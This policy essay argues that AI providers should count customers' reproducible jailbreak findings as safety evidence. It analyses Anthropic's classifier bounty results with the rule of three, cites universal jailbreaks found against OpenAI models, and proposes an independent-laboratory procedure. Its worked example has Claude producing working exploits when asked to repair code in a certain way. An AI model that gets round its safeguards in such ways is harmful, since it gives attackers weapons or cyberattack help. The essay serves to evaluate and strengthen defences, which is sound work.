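A provider might reasonably ask why it needs customers' findings when its own tests are so large. In a January 2026 paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues describe about 198,000 attempts to break the system that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

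The "rule of three" gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n* = 3 / 198,000 ≈ 0.000015

This is about 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, ten million comparable attempts would produce about 150 successes. The true number could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 150.

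One attack came close, getting the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in enough detail to count as a "high-risk vulnerability". Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, a definition this attack might meet. Counting one success instead of none raises the upper limit to about 2.4 in 100,000, or 240 successes in ten million attempts.

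The attempts were probably not independent either. The testers averaged nearly two a minute, so many must have been small variations on the one before. If 100 people made them, each following a single line of attack, it would be fairer to count 100 failures than 198,000. The upper limit would then be 3 successes per 100 similar attackers.

Hardly any of customers' ordinary requests are attacks, so they are not comparable to these attempts. If one request in 10,000 were a serious attempt to get past the safeguards, ten million requests would contain only 1,000 attempts. Even at the upper limit, the expected number of successes would be 0.015. A provider therefore cannot predict how many jailbreaks customers will find by multiplying its test result by its traffic. The result also does not cover the subjects that customers know best, because all eight questions were about weapons.

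The paper gives a reason for caution about relying on such figures. An earlier version of the classifiers withstood 569,000 attempts in the bounty without a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5 per 100,000 attempts. Experts working outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The limit applied to the bounty's participants and their methods, and the experts had better methods.

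Later universal jailbreaks support the same conclusion. The UK's AISI found one for GPT-5.5 within hours, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both are OpenAI models, so these jailbreaks do not disprove Anthropic's result, but they show that a strong result for one system is weak evidence about others, and a new method of attack can make even a sound result out of date.

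Anthropic has since produced more direct evidence by comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026 on three generations of its biological classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). For each generation and each of eight questions, it compared the system's best result with the best human submission. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, so the human testers had evidently missed a good deal. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

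### What customers can add

Customers test models in realistic settings, which a fixed list of questions cannot reproduce. But a bank's experience is of little use for assessing biological weapons risks, because its staff do not work with pathogens. Its experience is much more relevant to cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders make similar requests.

Some customers know a lot about biology too. In February, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. Exempt employees could help judge whether an answer that got past a classifier elsewhere would be useful to someone making a weapon, but they cannot find gaps in the classifier themselves because it does not check their requests.

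Widespread customer use without incident is poor evidence that a model's safeguards work. A company with 10,000 employees who each use a model for an hour a day exceeds the January test's 1,736 hours in a single day, but almost none of that time goes into attacking the safeguards. One failure that others can reproduce, however, is good evidence of a gap. A framework should therefore count customers' reproducible failures and deliberate tests, and give no credit for uneventful use.

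Outside findings also matter because providers judge their own safeguards. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute that gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade defined partly by "little external input".

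Customers are not fully independent of a provider whose model they need, but this dependence gives them a reason to keep quiet about problems, not to invent them. A report therefore deserves more trust when it comes from a company that would suffer if the model were restricted, unless the company would gain in some other way.

### Objections to counting them

Some customers would gain in another way, because they sell rival models or own part of the provider. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in it from reviewing its Risk Reports, which rules out Amazon and Google. The same ban would be too strict for people who report jailbreaks, because someone else can test a reported technique, whereas readers have to trust a reviewer's judgement. A declaration of interests and an independent test should be enough to establish whether the technique works.

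Confidentiality is a practical obstacle to counting customer findings. A bank's evidence may contain its payment software, and publishing the prompt that got past the safeguards would help attackers. But a tester can usually reproduce the technique on substitute code, and readers of a Risk Report do not need the prompt. Anthropic already redacts Risk Reports to honour contracts and protect public safety, and it discloses that each redaction exists.

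Many customers also lack the skill to test a safeguard well. They will report flukes, which will take staff time away from serious findings. Anthropic's automated results strengthen this objection, since a system that outperforms the best bounty hunter will presumably outperform most customers. But the comparison covered only eight set questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the outcome itself. Customers are most useful for noticing failures that nobody had thought to test for. A provider should screen out weak reports and should never treat the absence of reports from unskilled customers as a sign of safety.

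A company or an official could also use a report to hurt a developer. If any report could restrict a model, a competitor might hold one back until launch day. Anthropic's complaint in June about "verbal evidence" was reasonable, whatever one thinks of the finding, because nobody can reproduce a conversation. A framework can discourage such tactics by requiring written evidence and letting a report trigger a test but not a restriction.

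The last objection is that customers could make safeguards weaker. A company whose programmers are blocked every day has more reason to complain about that than to report a bypass. If Anthropic treated both as customer findings, the complaints would probably outnumber the bypasses, and Anthropic would have a financial reason to act on them. Wrongly blocked work is a problem that a provider should measure. But it isn't evidence that a safeguard stops attackers, so the provider should record it separately and not let it offset a proven failure.

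### A procedure for outside reports

These arguments support using every credible customer finding to fix safeguards, but requiring independent reproduction before a finding counts as formal evidence or a trigger. The following procedure would do this, with suggested time limits that fit the draft testing clause.

| Step | Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared interests | The finder lists its investments in the provider, rival products, current disputes and anyone else it has told. | Hidden motives |
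| Independent reproduction | A laboratory with no financial interest in either company repeats the technique on substitute material, on harder targets and on other models. | Flukes, confidentiality and self-grading |
| Published threshold | A low-severity finding goes to the engineers. A medium one must also appear in the next Risk Report. A high or critical one obliges the provider to restrict the affected use until a re-test shows that the fix works. | Arbitrary reactions |
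| Fixed time | The laboratory reports within 10 days and the provider decides within 14. If someone is exploiting the weakness, the provider decides within three. | Delay |
| Yearly totals | The provider publishes how many reports it received, how many the laboratory reproduced, how severe they were, how long decisions took and how often it overruled the laboratory. | Quiet neglect |

For cyberattacks, the threshold could use Anthropic's draft severity scale. Biological weapons need a different measure, and the January paper suggests one. A jailbreak could count as high-severity if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

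A provider can restrict a model without withdrawing it. CNAS lists several responses for governments, from patching the jailbreak or correcting the safeguards more broadly to limiting access to verified users or, in the most severe case, cutting off the public. A provider could choose the mildest step from the same list that would stop the harm.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a software company finds that Claude writes working exploits when asked to repair code in a certain way. The technique works in 12 of 40 attempts. The company reports it to Anthropic, discloses that it sells a competing coding model, and says it has told nobody else.

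The laboratory repeats the technique 200 times on substitute software and succeeds 50 times, so the true rate is probably between 19% and 32%. It then tries 20 harder programs that weaker models cannot exploit, and Claude exploits three. This second test is the important one because it shows that the technique gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. On day 10 the laboratory rates the finding as high. The finder has a rival product, but that no longer matters much because a disinterested party has also obtained the result.

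On day 14 Anthropic decides to send this kind of repair request to an older model unless it comes from a verified security team. Its engineers train a new classifier, and on day 35 the laboratory reports that the technique has failed 300 times in a row. By the rule of three, the technique's success rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Anthropic lifts the restriction and describes the episode in its next Risk Report, including how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks.

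If Claude had broken none of the harder programs, and weaker models had matched it on the rest, the laboratory would have rated the finding low. The engineers could still have used the finding, but nobody would have lost access.

### Costs and remaining weaknesses

Testing would be cheap for a large provider. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a year and spends two hours screening each, which takes about one employee's working year. Sending 50 of those reports to the laboratory at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million. Anthropic would pay about the same amount in bounties for 33 universal jailbreaks.

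Restrictions would cost far more, and customers would bear most of the expense. If the restriction in the example took ten minutes a week from each of 100,000 programmers, they would lose almost 17,000 hours a week. At $100 an hour, that is about $1.7 million a week, or $5 million over the three weeks.

A suitable laboratory may be hard to find, because few organisations have the necessary skills and many of those depend on income from testing models for the same providers. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers should not depend entirely on such work, and a laboratory would need to meet a similar standard.

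Providers and finders could also manipulate a published threshold. A provider could fix a technique just enough to lower its rating from high to medium, and a finder could split one broad jailbreak into several reports or exaggerate it to get attention. Yearly totals might expose a pattern, but a low total could mean that safeguards are strong, that customers are discouraged from reporting, or that they want to keep using their workarounds.

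A company's framework also cannot bind a government. Officials who believe a model is dangerous may not wait 14 days for a laboratory, and if an attack is under way, they may be right not to. The procedure would at least give them a written result to examine.

Finally, the provider could remove the trigger when it became inconvenient. Anthropic updated its policy four times between the February rewrite and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2. Any change needs the board's approval, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. Customers would therefore know about the removal, but they could not stop it unless their contracts also required the procedure.
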